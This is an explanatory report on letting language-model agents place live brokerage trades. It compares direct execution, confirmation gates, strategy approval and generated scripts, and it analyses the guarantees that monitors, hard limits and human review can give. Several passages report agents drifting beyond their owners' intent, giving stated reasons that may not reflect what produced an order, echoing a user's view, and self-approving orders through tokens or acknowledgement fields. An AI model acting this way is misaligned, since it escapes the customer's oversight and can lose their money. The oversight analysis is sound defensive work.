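# Should AI agents place live trades? What human confirmation and code review can guarantee

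## How a language model comes to place a trade, and the positions on whether it should

Agentic trading is the use of a language model to operate a brokerage account. A customer states a goal in ordinary language, and the model looks up prices, works out an order and, where the broker allows it, sends that order to the market. The model works as an agent, which means that a program runs it in a loop and gives it tools, so that some of its text output causes actions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the loop as perceiving market information, reasoning about it, executing trades and learning from the outcome.

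Software placed trades long before language models did. Many brokers offer an API, an interface that lets a program read an account and submit orders. A conventional trading program sends the same order whenever it meets the same conditions, but a language model may not, and a wrong order can lose money within seconds. This raises the questions of whether an agent should place live trades at all and, if so, whether a person should first approve each order, the plan behind the orders, or a program the model has written.

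### Brokers open their accounts to agents

Most brokers that admit agents do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside services. The broker runs an MCP server, which offers tools such as "get a quote" or "place an order", and the customer's AI application connects to it. On May 27, 2026, Robinhood, a US broker with roughly 29 million customers, began letting customers connect their own agents this way to a separately funded account, at first for shares only (Robinhood, 2026). Abhishek Fatehpuria, a product executive there, told Fortune (2026) that the company intended the service for early adopters. On September 29, Robinhood announced agents built into its own app, which need no technical setup. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that every customer would have access that week, but some were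 still waiting five weeks later.

By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, according to Robinhood (2026), and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" at that rate, but a tool use can also be a price lookup or a balance check. Thirty million a day is about 200 per account, far more than anyone would expect if they were all trades. Robinhood gave no figure for orders in its announcement. Inskip (2026), who tests brokers for the comparison site StockBrokers.com, gives the best industry-wide count in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*. As of November 2, seven of the 14 US brokers she reviews ran their own MCP servers, all launched in 2026.

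### From a sentence to a fill

Roberts gives "Buy $200 of Ford stock" as an example of what a customer can tell one of Robinhood's agents. Before receiving that instruction, the AI application fetches the broker's list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and an input schema, which specifies the fields a request must contain and the type of value each field takes. The list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* includes `search`, which turns a company name into a ticker symbol, `get_equity_quotes` for prices, `review_equity_order` for a simulated order with warnings, and `place_equity_order` for a real one. The application passes the broker's list to the model along with the customer's instruction.

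The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A tool call is part of this text, written in a set format with the tool's name and values for its fields. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs such calls, uses the term "model-controlled" for this. These random choices therefore determine whether the agent looks up Ford's ticker or supplies F from memory, whether it fetches a price first, whether it runs the simulation, and what it writes in the fields of the order. An operator can set the software to take the most probable token every time, which makes repeated runs more alike, but that token may still be wrong.

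The customer's sentence also leaves some details open, including the type of order. A market order buys or sells at the best price available and usually executes at once, but the price is not guaranteed. A limit order sets the worst acceptable price and may never execute if the market does not reach it. When a customer trades by hand, the default order type depends on the time of day and on whether the customer is buying or selling, according to Robinhood's *Limit order*. An agent may have to choose the order type itself.

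Once the application sends the call, ordinary code takes over. MCP requires a server to validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, and Robinhood's server accepts an agent's orders only for the agentic account. This validation catches an unknown tool, a missing field or a value out of range, but not a mistaken order that is well formed. If Ford trades at $12, for example, an order for 200 dollars buys about 16.7 shares, while an order for 200 shares costs $2,400. Both orders are valid, so if the account holds $3,000 and no size limit applies, the broker has no reason to refuse either. Under MCP, the application should return errors such as an out-of-range value to the model so that it can adjust the call and try again. The model generates the second attempt by the same sampling process as the first.

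If the order passes, Robinhood's code converts the $200 into a number of shares and seeks the best available price, as Robinhood's *Fractional shares* explains. The order may go to an exchange or to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell on its own account. When the order is matched with a willing seller, it executes in whole or in part, which is called a fill. The language model is not involved in these steps, but the result still varies because the price depends on who else is trading. *Understanding Order Types*, an investor bulletin from staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the example of a market order for 1,000 shares at $3.00 in which 500 shares fill at $3.00 and the other 500 at a higher price. Chance therefore enters the Ford purchase both in the model's sampling and in the market, and a limit order restricts only the price.

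The customer or the agent can usually cancel an order until it is filled. Robinhood's *Market order* explains that an order placed outside regular hours waits for the next opening, so a mistake made on a Saturday may sit until Monday morning. On a weekday afternoon, a market order for a heavily traded stock leaves almost no time to cancel. Robinhood's *Cancel or replace an order* makes clear that a filled order can't be canceled, because someone else has already sold the shares and taken the money. The customer can sell the shares, but only as a new trade at the price available then.

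Regulators void some trades, but few of the kind an agent might place by mistake. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, defines a "clearly erroneous" trade broadly in *11891. General*, as one with an obvious error in any term, including the number of shares or the identity of the security. Its tests for cancelling a trade are much narrower. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* covers trades in listed stocks that take place off the exchanges, for instance with a market maker. During normal hours, it limits review mostly to trading halts and failures of the price bands that restrain extreme moves. Outside those hours, a trade in a stock priced at $25 or less must generally be at least 20% away from the reference price to qualify. If an agent bought 200 shares of Ford at the going price instead of $200 worth,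 the trade would stand.

### Four arrangements

A person can step in at several points along this path, or at none. Four arrangements cover most of what brokers and customers do.

| Arrangement | What a person approves | What the model still settles when an order goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | No individual order | Whether to trade, what, how much and on what terms |
| Confirmation gate | Each order, before it goes to the market | The contents of the proposal |
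| Strategy-level approval | A plan or rule, once | How the plan applies on each occasion, unless the broker has turned it into fixed code |
| Generated script | A program, after reading and testing it | Nothing, because the program computes the order |

Robinhood lets outside agents execute trades directly when the customer leaves trade approvals off. With Interactive Brokers' standard connection, the agent drafts an instruction and the customer submits it from the broker's own platform. At Public, another US broker, the customer describes a strategy in plain language and confirms it once, and the later trades run without further confirmation. A customer can also trade without an MCP server by asking a model for a program, reading it, trying it out, and running it against the broker's API.

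Real systems mix these. Interactive Brokers added an optional mode in October 2026 that lets qualified clients' agents submit orders on their own, within a partition of the account. Webull requires confirmation for orders sent through its hosted server, but not for those sent through software on the customer's own machine. If a script uses a language model to score the morning's headlines and buys when the score is high, a person has reviewed the code, but the decision to trade still depends partly on the model's sampled output.

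### The positions

Robinhood makes the most prominent case for direct execution, although it turns approvals on by default for its built-in agents. Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, says the company gives customers access to "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". The company also argues that an agent can act as soon as a condition is met, and it plans a feature called Loops that would repeat a standing instruction around the clock. Robinhood already takes orders in hundreds of stocks from Sunday evening to Friday evening and plans to add weekends, pending regulatory review, which would add to the hours when nobody is awake to approve a trade. Another argument is that agents are more disciplined than their owners. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives the example of an agent told to buy $100 of a stock, with the made-up ticker ROAR, whenever it falls by at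 least 2% in a day. That agent should buy even on a day when its owner would have lost their nerve. If an agent goes wrong, it can spend only the money in the separate account.

For all this to work, the agent must turn instructions into the intended orders nearly every time, because no person checks the orders before they are filled. The discipline argument holds only if the agent interprets the same instruction the same way from month to month. Access to professional tools must improve results, not just increase trading. The separate account does not make a loss less likely, and it caps the loss only if the customer does not add money after a bad week and the agent holds nothing that can lose more than it cost.

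Inskip prefers that a person approve every order. She accepts that this is slower, and would rather delete an agent's mistaken draft than discover that the order has been filled. The MCP specification similarly recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show the inputs before sending them. It does not require either, and it leaves the design of the interaction to whoever builds the application.

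Inskip's own test shows what a gate requires of the person approving orders. She told Claude, Anthropic's model, that she expected USO, an oil fund then at $127.66, to reach $140 within two weeks, and had it draft a bull call spread at Interactive Brokers. This is a pair of options, one bought and one sold, that gains if the price rises, up to a ceiling. Claude chose the later of two expiry dates partly because it offered "an extra week of time for the same cost". That reasoning was backwards. If the fund hit $140 just before the earlier expiry, the later spread would be worth about $6.30 a share and the earlier one about $8.30. The order was properly drafted, but the reasoning for it was wrong. Inskip caught the mistake because she knows how options lose value over time, and she concludes that a gate provides a chance of catching a bad order but no guarantee. The position therefore depends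 on approvers who read each order, can spot a problem from the information shown to them, and keep doing so after many sound proposals. It also depends on prices not moving too far while the order waits.

The case for trading only through scripts rests on the difference between an instruction and a rule. An agent can take the ROAR example as written. To turn it into a program, someone has to decide whether the 2% fall is measured from yesterday's close or today's opening, whether a second dip on the same day triggers a second purchase, and what happens when the cash runs out. An agent may decide these points anew each time, whereas a script fixes them in code that a person can read, run against past prices (a backtest) and repeat with the same result. Brokers that offer agent products do little to advocate trading only this way. The closest example is in Robinhood's May announcement, where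 an active trader backtests a strategy of buying oversold stocks and then deploys it, but through an agent.

Scripts are the safer choice only if review finds the faults that matter, and many of these customers cannot read code. Backtests must also carry some information about the future, and the market must stay within the situations the rule was written for, because a script will keep repeating an error.

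The remaining position is to keep agents away from trading systems. One reason is scope drift, in which an agent given a narrow task starts doing things its owner never intended, or shifts from one strategy to another as it accumulates memory. The other is poor auditability, because the model's stated reasons for a losing order may not be what produced it. Xia and colleagues call for structured decision logs, so that explanations match what the agent did, and for firm risk boundaries against "catastrophic drift". But they treat these as engineering work on trading agents and do not argue for a ban.

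Among brokers, Charles Schwab comes closest to barring agents from trading. According to Inskip, its chief executive said in October 2026 that the MCP servers it plans would let clients check balances and do research but not move money. Fidelity, Ally Invest, Firstrade and Merrill Edge have no public API, which keeps agents out but does not show whether the firms object to them in principle. Exclusion is right if outside limits cannot contain drift, better logs cannot make an agent's orders traceable, and customers lose little without agents. It must also be enforceable, and Inskip found that several community-built MCP servers, none approved by Schwab, already connect agents to its official trading API.

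## What can be guaranteed in principle

When a customer lets an agent trade, ordinary code can guarantee that no order will break a stated rule, such as a maximum of $1,000 per order. But because nobody has written down everything the customer wants, no check can guarantee that every order will be the one they had in mind.

### Rules and wishes

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a program can enforce by watching another program's steps and halting it before a forbidden one. Such a monitor can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where the steps taken so far are enough to reveal a violation. Examples are "no order above $1,000", "no more than 20 orders a day" and "never sell shares the account does not hold". The monitor cannot enforce "the agent will eventually sell this stock", because the sale could always happen later.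 With a deadline, it could detect that the sale had not happened, but a monitor that can only block orders could not make the sale itself.

Monitors can also be combined, so if one checks order size and another checks the number of orders, the system enforces both rules. The rules can be quite specific. In *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a test of controls on trading agents, a coded gate rejected any order that would have traded against the agent's own resting order. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes stating limits in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, so that an order over the limit fails its proof and never leaves the gateway. However, a rule that is stricter than necessary will block good orders, and a monitor can satisfy every rule of this kind by blocking all orders.

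The customer's wish is harder to specify. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of asking a model for code to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The code could keep a single 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that appears twice and return 1, 3, 4. Only the user can say which is right. A better checker would not help. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) explains that a formal specification may allow programs the user would reject, and that the missing detail is probably missing from the user's own description too, or it would already be in the specification.

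Each extra rule stops more mistaken orders, but not all of them. A $500 cap would have stopped the order for 200 shares of Ford that should have been for $200 worth, but it would not stop a $200 order for the wrong carmaker. The person confirming the order may catch that mistake because they know which company they meant, but requiring confirmation can't guarantee that they will.

### How errors add up

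If an agent gets each order wrong with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that n orders are all correct is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For illustration, if p = 0.5% and the agent sends 20 orders a day (measured error rates come later), the chance of at least one wrong order is about 9.5% in a day and 39% in a five-day week, and it passes one half on the seventh trading day. Over a year of 250 trading days, the agent would send 5,000 orders, of which 25 would be wrong on average.

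An agent can have that error rate even if it rarely makes a mistake at any single step. To place an order, it may have to find the ticker, fetch a price, choose an order type, calculate a quantity and fill in the fields. If it gets each of these five steps right 99.9% of the time, and an error in any of them makes the order wrong, about 0.5% of its orders will be wrong.

The independence assumption is only a starting point. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fits agents' results on a set of software and research tasks fairly well. At a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a 90.5% chance of a clean day becomes 82% for two days. Other results depart from this formula in both directions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports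 that, in software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found that agents completed 74.4% of 20-step chains, compared with the 41.4% expected if errors were independent, although part of the gap arose because the grading did not recheck every intermediate step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly.

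The expected number of wrong orders in a trading account is n × p whether or not errors cluster, so it is still 25 a year. Clustering changes their timing: if errors come in bursts of five, the account has five bad episodes a year, with long error-free stretches between them that make the agent easier to trust. During a burst, several wrong orders may go out in one afternoon, each building on the last.

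If a confirmation gate is added and the approver catches 80% of wrong orders, about five a year still get through. To stop the other 20, the approver has to read all 5,000 orders, of which one in 200 is wrong. At half a minute per order, that takes about 42 hours a year. An approver who also mistakenly rejects 1% of the sound orders will block about 50 of them. The number of wrong orders that get through is proportional to the miss rate, so later sections give the miss rates that experimenters have measured in people.

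### When the approver and the agent miss the same things

The figure of five assumes that the approver is as likely to catch the agent's mistakes as any others. Safety engineers have learned not to assume this. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that if two components each fail once in 1,000 demands, we can't conclude that both fail together only once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, so when one component fails, the demand was probably a hard one and the other component is more likely to fail too.

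The effect can be large. Suppose 500 of the year's 5,000 orders are hard to judge, perhaps because they involve options, and 20 of the agent's 25 mistakes fall among them. Suppose also that the approver misses 65% of mistakes in hard orders and 15% in easy ones. A test that planted mistakes at random among all the orders would still find a 20% miss rate. But because the agent's mistakes are concentrated in the hard orders, 13 of the 20 hard ones get through and about one of the five easy ones, so roughly 14 wrong orders reach the market instead of five. In the worst case, the approver misses exactly the mistakes the agent makes, and all 25 go through. The oil-fund spread in Inskip's test was a hard order of this kind, since a customer who made the model's mistake about option prices would have approved it.

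Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose measuring this overlap directly for doctors and diagnostic models. In their made-up example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, or 2.1 times as often. A broker could run the same comparison on orders with known mistakes if approvers judged each order before seeing the agent's reasons. This precaution matters because independence can vanish once the two parties interact. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. Similarly, if a customer states a market view and then asks an agent to assess it, the agent may just repeat that view.

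Having a second model give approval instead of a person saves the 42 hours, but the second model is probably a less independent check. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot synthetic images. The correlation between two models' correct answers was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate, so using better models will not necessarily make the check more independent.

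Littlewood and Rushby consider a different case, in which a complex component is paired with one so simple that it may contain no faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a protection system of about 100,000 lines of code has a hard-wired backup. The simple component either contains a fault or doesn't before any case arises, so a difficult case can't make a fault more likely, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. If an agent proposes an oversized order once in 1,000 times, and there is one chance in 100 that the size check is faulty, the chance of an oversized order getting through is at most one in 100,000. This is a strong argument for hard limits, but it applies only to mistakes that break a written rule.

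### Scattered errors and repeated errors

A generated script fails differently because one fault can affect every order. Suppose review leaves a 0.5% chance of such a fault. The expected number of wrong orders in a year of 5,000 is again 25, but there is a 99.5% chance that none are wrong and a 0.5% chance that all of them are.

| Arrangement | Expected wrong orders a year | What a year looks like |
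|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, 0.5% error rate | 25 | Usually 15 to 35 |
| Agent with a gate that catches 80%, errors unrelated | 5 | Usually 1 to 10 |
| Agent with the same gate, errors shared as above | 14 | Usually 7 to 21 |
| Script with a 0.5% chance of a fault in every order | 25 | None, or 5,000 |

*The ranges for the agent assume that its mistakes do not cluster.*

If each wrong order costs $10, the agent loses about $250 a year, while the script loses either nothing or $50,000. A customer could reasonably prefer either. The $50,000 loss assumes that nobody looks at the account for a year. If the customer checks the fills every evening and would recognize the fault, they can stop the script after 20 wrong orders, which reduces its expected number of wrong orders from 25 to 0.1. Daily checking helps much less with an agent whose mistakes are scattered, because there is no faulty line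 of code to fix after a wrong order. An evening check can also come too late if the software trades quickly. In 2012, software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

A fixed program computes the same order whenever it receives the same prices, clock time and broker replies, so its faults repeat and it is easier to test than an agent. A tester can replay a failure, correct the line responsible and keep the case as a permanent test. An agent may produce the right order in a test and a different one the next time, even with the same inputs, because its model samples its output.

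Both patterns have exceptions. A script that mishandles stock splits may run correctly for a year and then get every split wrong. An agent can repeat an error if it misreads an instruction once and stores the misreading. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the agents had seen or written something that contradicted the mistake while there was still time to fix it, but they ignored it in 88% of those cases.

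### What a clean record can show

Many customers will try an agent on simulated money first and move to real money if nothing goes wrong. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest error rate consistent with n clean trials at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this 3/n rule to surgeons who had yet to see a complication, for samples of more than 30.

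Three hundred clean paper trades, or 15 days at 20 orders a day, therefore still allow an error rate of 1%, which would mean 50 wrong orders a year. To bring the limit down to one wrong order a year, a customer would need 15,000 clean trades, which would take three years, and the model would have to stay the same throughout. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes a gate for agents' actions, calculate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) that ten clean approvals leave open an error rate as high as 25.9%. That figure is an upper limit, not a forecast. If every error rate seemed equally likely at the outset, the chance that the eleventh action fails would be about 8%.

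The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble future trading. Three hundred orders placed during two calm weeks provide little evidence of how an agent would behave in a crash. Replaying the same day through a script 300 times counts as one trial, because the result can't change.

Taneja and Weber raise a subtler problem with switching approvals off after a good run. If the approver was rejecting the bad orders, a clean record is partly evidence about the approver, whom the customer is about to remove. Waiting for a long enough streak does not solve this either. It takes 598 clean orders in a row to bring the limit down to 0.5%. But if the customer restarts the count after each mistake, an agent whose true error rate is exactly 0.5% will eventually produce such a streak, after 3,807 orders on average.

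### Why small programs can be verified

Testing covers only the cases somebody tried, and no tool can read any script and always report correctly whether it could ever send an order above $1,000. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem applies to questions about what a program does, as opposed to what its text looks like. Unless the answer is the same for every program, no method can answer such a question correctly for all of them.

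No tool can always determine whether a script will send an order. Suppose we take any program that has no access to the account and add a final line that sends an order for $2,000. The new script sends the order only if the original program finishes. A tool that could always determine whether the order is sent could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

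The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. The way around the theorem is to keep programs within a form that a method can handle, and to reject any program the method can't settle. Suppose a script can reach the broker only through one ten-line function, which rejects any order above $1,000. A reviewer has to understand those ten lines and make sure that no other code holds the account's credentials. Then no order will exceed $1,000, even if the strategy is a thousand lines long and full of mistakes. Lahiri describes special-purpose languages that take this further, in which a user's specification is complete enough for a tool to generate code that provably meets it.

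A proof still guarantees only what its specification states. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but an automated check found that an empty answer always satisfied it. Similarly, a trading script that never buys anything satisfies the rule "buy only after a 2% fall".

The model must also not control the rules. Some prototypes use a language model to translate a written policy into limits. Xia and colleagues point out that this brings randomness back into a layer that should behave the same way every time. A person can remove that randomness by reading the resulting limits once and freezing them. *AllPath* (2026) describes a similar restriction on permissions. Its trading agent can revise its own strategy and tighten a stop (the price at which it sells to limit a loss), but it can't promote itself to trading without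 approval.

### How much an account can lose

The strongest guarantee a retail customer can get comes from the type of account. If an agent can only buy shares with cash already in the account, and can only sell shares the account holds, it can't lose more than the account contains. This is true no matter how badly the model trades or whether somebody manipulates it, as long as the broker enforces these restrictions and nobody adds money.

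If an agent can borrow money or shares, the customer can lose more than they put into the account. Suppose an agent buys $2,000 of stock on margin, using $1,000 of the customer's money and $1,000 borrowed from the broker. If the stock drops 60% before anyone can sell, the shares are worth $800, and the customer has lost the whole $1,000 and owes another $200 plus interest. The SEC's bulletin *Understanding Margin Accounts* warns of this risk. Short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later, has no maximum loss because there is no limit to how high the price can go.

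Leaving out one part of an options trade can greatly increase the possible loss. Wang and Saxena (2026) give an example in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* that uses two puts, contracts that let their holder sell 100 shares at a fixed price. The agent sells a put that fixes the price at $100 and buys one that fixes it at $95 as protection, taking in $1 a share overall. The most it can lose is $400. If it leaves out the protective put, which it might do after reading a misleading article, the possible loss is $9,900. A cap on the number of contracts sold would not catch the omission, because that number and the view on the stock are the same in both cases. The check has to compute the largest possible loss on the whole position.

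Limits on single orders also don't cap the total cost of trading. An agent that sends 200 orders of $1,000 in a day, each costing 0.1% in poor prices, loses $200 even if it picks no bad stocks. Over a year this comes to $50,000, half of a $100,000 account, even though every order passes a $1,000 cap. The 0.1% is realistic, based on tests with real orders. *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (Schwarz, Barber and colleagues, 2025) reports on 85,000 market orders placed through six accounts at five brokers. Buying and then selling cost between 0.07% and 0.46% on average, before commissions. At those rates, 100 purchases and 100 sales of $1,000 would cost $70 to $460 a day.

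A limit on the number of orders closes most of this gap, and AllPath enforces one alongside its cap on order value. With 20 orders of $1,000 a day, the same trading costs would be $20. But a simple count includes both purchases and sales, so an agent that has used its 20 orders on purchases can't sell later that day, even if the customer would want it to. A daily loss limit halts trading once the account has fallen by a set amount, but shares the agent already holds can still open far lower the next morning.

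### Between approval and execution

A confirmation gate adds a delay during which prices move, so the trade may no longer match what the person approved. If a stock typically moves 2% over a trading day, and moves grow with the square root of time, it will typically move about 0.55% in half an hour. That is several times the trading cost in the example above. For a long-term purchase, the change is about as likely to help as to hurt. For an order that reacts to news, the delay may eliminate the expected profit.

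A limit order protects a customer from a price worse than the limit, but it can still fill after the customer would have changed their mind. Suppose a customer approves buying Ford at up to $12, and bad news then lowers the price to $10. The order fills at about $10, though the customer may no longer want the shares.

The account can also change after the agent proposes a trade. Two purchases may each keep a holding under 10% of the account when the agent proposes them, but together exceed that limit once a person has approved both. The system therefore has to check hard limits when it sends each order, even if it already checked them at the proposal stage.

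The order may also change after approval, if the software tells the model about the approval and the model writes the tool call again. If a reply from the broker gets lost, the order may already be in the market, and an agent that retries can buy twice on one approval. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost reply duplicated the action in 53% of trials. The usual defense is to attach a unique key to each request, so that the receiving system recognizes a repeat and ignores it. In LIMBO, another benchmark they cite, a key on every request cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. But this defense may fail with an agent if software derives the key from the request's wording, because the model can word the second attempt differently.

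Ordinary code can close this part of the gap by storing the exact order the person saw, attaching the key to the approval, and sending that order once, within a time limit, without involving the model again. A monitor can enforce the rule "Nothing goes out except what a person approved, once, within 60 seconds." The broker tastytrade has a similar-looking check, in which the agent must use a token from a trial run within 60 seconds to place the order. But Wang and Saxena note that the same agent obtains and uses the token, so it shows only that two of the agent's calls agree.

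Under strategy-level approval, the gap between approval and order can last as long as the plan does. A customer who approves a plan in June has also approved the orders it produces in November, under market conditions nobody had seen when the plan was written.

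## What brokers' systems enforce, what regulators ask, and who bears a loss

Customers who rely on a confirmation gate, which holds an order until it is approved, need to know who or what can approve it. At some brokers, only the customer can, by pressing a button in the broker's own app. At others, the customer's AI application prompts for approval. At tastytrade, the agent can approve the order itself.

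Brokers' product documents are good evidence on this point because they describe what the software will refuse to do. They don't report how many agent orders were wrong or how many of these errors customers caught. They also go out of date quickly. Inskip found that all seven brokers with their own MCP servers had changed their offering in the three months before November 2, 2026.

### Confirmation in the broker's own app

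Orders that an agent drafts through Interactive Brokers' standard connection appear under an "AI Instructions" tab in the trading platform, where the customer can edit, discard or submit them (Praissman, 2026, *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account*).

A draft can wait there for days, and the one in Inskip's oil-fund test would expire only after seven. A stock that typically moves 2% in a day will typically move about 4.5% over five trading days, so the reasons for the trade may no longer hold when the customer opens the tab. This delay is less harmful than one after approval, because the customer can still check the current price and change the limit before submitting.

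Webull's hosted server now works similarly. It has seven order tools, for assets such as stocks, futures and crypto, and each creates an "instruction" that the customer must confirm in Webull's phone or desktop app. The agent can list and withdraw pending instructions but has no tool for confirming them. Webull added these tools to its documentation on September 16, according to its *Change Logs* (2026), and Inskip dates the confirmation requirement from September 29. TradeStation also sends no order until the customer approves it, she reports, although it publishes less about its controls.

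These gates protect only one connection to an account, which may have others. A Webull customer who also installs the local server lets the agent place orders in the main account without confirmation, within any caps in force. An anonymous commenter on Praissman's article said they had used Claude to build their own trading application in a programming language they didn't know, and could now "automate anything".

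An agent that controls a web browser creates a bigger gap. If the customer has logged in to the broker's website, the agent can press the submit button just as a person would. Interactive Brokers warns in *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* that customers who link such agents give them "full control of your account, without any controls or limits". The company can therefore guarantee that a draft from its standard connection stays a draft until it is submitted in the platform, but it can't guarantee that a person submits it.

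### Confirmation in the AI application

Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, relies on the customer's AI application to ask for approval. Kraken marks the tools that place orders or that withdraw or transfer money as "dangerous". Each time the AI calls one, Kraken's server sends the application a request called an elicitation, the application shows it to the customer, and the call runs only if the customer agrees.

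Some applications can't display these requests. Kraken explains that the call then runs once the model sets a field named `acknowledged` to true. The model writes this field just as it writes the ticker and the quantity, so the field adds no independent check. Kraken tells customers with such an application to rely on the application's own approval prompt. Customers can also turn the gate off when they start the server.

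This improves on the summer version, in which the model's acknowledgement was the only check. In July, Kraken said that version worked "without relying on the agent's judgment alone", even though the agent supplied the acknowledgement.

Whether the application itself asks for confirmation depends on its settings. Inskip shows that Claude's desktop application lets a customer choose, for each of the broker's tools, whether to allow it always, ask each time or block it. Someone who gets tired of approving price lookups may choose "always allow" for the order tool as well, and after that nobody sees the orders in advance. Labels on the tools can make this less likely. According to tastytrade's *MCP Server*, 70 of that broker's 84 tools only read data, and each tool is labeled, so an application can approve the read-only ones automatically and keep asking about the rest.

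The broker's software can't detect which setting the customer chose. Even if the server sends an elicitation, it receives only the application's reply, and a developer could write an application that accepts every request.

### A token the agent obtains for itself

tastytrade requires a trial run before every order, with a token to prove that it took place. Suppose a customer asks for $200 of Ford stock and the agent misreads this as 200 shares. The order would go through these steps:

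1. The agent calls the trial-run tool with the full order for 200 shares. tastytrade checks the order without sending it, and returns any errors along with the order's effect on the account's buying power.
2. The server computes a hash of the order and of the address it is meant for. A hash is a short code that comes out differently if anything in the input changes. The server gives the agent a token bound to that hash.
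3. Within 60 seconds, the agent calls the order tool with the same order and the token.
4. The server computes the hash again. If the two match and the token is unused, the order passes this check.

The mistaken order passes because the agent previewed 200 shares and then submitted 200. If it had previewed 20 and submitted 200, the server would have refused the order. The token guarantees that the order did not change between preview and submission. Inskip credits tastytrade with stating plainly that this check is not human approval.

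In its announcement, tastytrade wrote that "the account owner must confirm every trade", but its software does not enforce this. The company's legal disclosures, which allow for "automated or unattended trading", match what the software enforces. tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart*, a guide for agents, tells them to get explicit human approval before they trade with real money, but the order system does not check whether they did.

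The token also gives limited protection against buying twice. An agent can't use one token for two orders, but if the broker's reply gets lost, the agent can run a second preview, obtain a second token and buy again. tastytrade does not detect repeated submissions, so avoiding a duplicate depends on the agent checking first. The *Agent Quickstart* tells developers to put a unique identifier on each order and, when a reply is uncertain, to search the account's orders for that identifier before trying again.

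Two tools that cancel orders need no token, but cancelling can be risky. If the order was a stop that would have sold a falling stock, the account immediately loses that protection.

### Approving a strategy, or turning approval off

Inskip reports that once a customer has approved a strategy in Public's Agentic Brokerage, Public does not alert them before a trade or wait for an answer. Customers also can't set a dollar cap or practice with simulated money. Public's disclosure lists money transfers among the things an agent can do.

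Customers therefore have to write into the strategy the limits that some other brokers put in code. A customer who writes "buy $100 of Ford whenever it falls 2% in a day" and gives no total will spend $1,500 in a quarter with fifteen such days. Since October, customers have been able to open a dedicated account for agents, whose balance could serve as a cap, but Inskip notes that Public does not say whether a customer can restrict an MCP connection to that account.

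Robinhood makes approval a setting, and the default depends on the agent. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises approvals as "turned on by default", which is true of the agents built into its app. For outside agents that connect through MCP, Inskip found the setting off by default. Finder, another comparison site, says Robinhood has not yet given the setting to every customer with an outside agent. When the setting is on, the agent proposes a trade and the customer places it in the Robinhood app, a process much like Webull's. When it is off, the agent places most orders without approval, although Robinhood says certain trades may still need it.

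The looser default applies to the agents Robinhood knows least about. Robinhood supplies the tools and interface for its built-in agents, but an outside agent can be any application that supports MCP. Outside agents arrived in May, before the approval setting existed, so Robinhood may have left approvals off by default to avoid interrupting agents that customers were already running.

Scheduled trading makes approving each order much harder. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which the company wrote for employees testing the built-in agent before its release, describes automations that can run as often as every minute and place one or more trades each time. At that rate, an automation would run 390 times in a regular trading day, and a tester who had to approve each trade could face hundreds of proposals. Without approvals, the automation could keep trading until the tester paused or deleted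 it. The terms for customers may differ.

### Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading

Autonomous Trading relies on account restrictions instead of approval of individual orders. The customer moves cash from the main account into the agent's "AI Partition". Interactive Brokers limits the amount and does not let customers move existing holdings into the partition.

Inside the partition, the agent can trade eligible stocks and stock options, using orders that expire at the end of the day. It can't borrow money, sell short, or buy fractional shares, penny stocks or Canadian stocks. The broker also limits how quickly the agent can submit orders. Only individual accounts without margin qualify.

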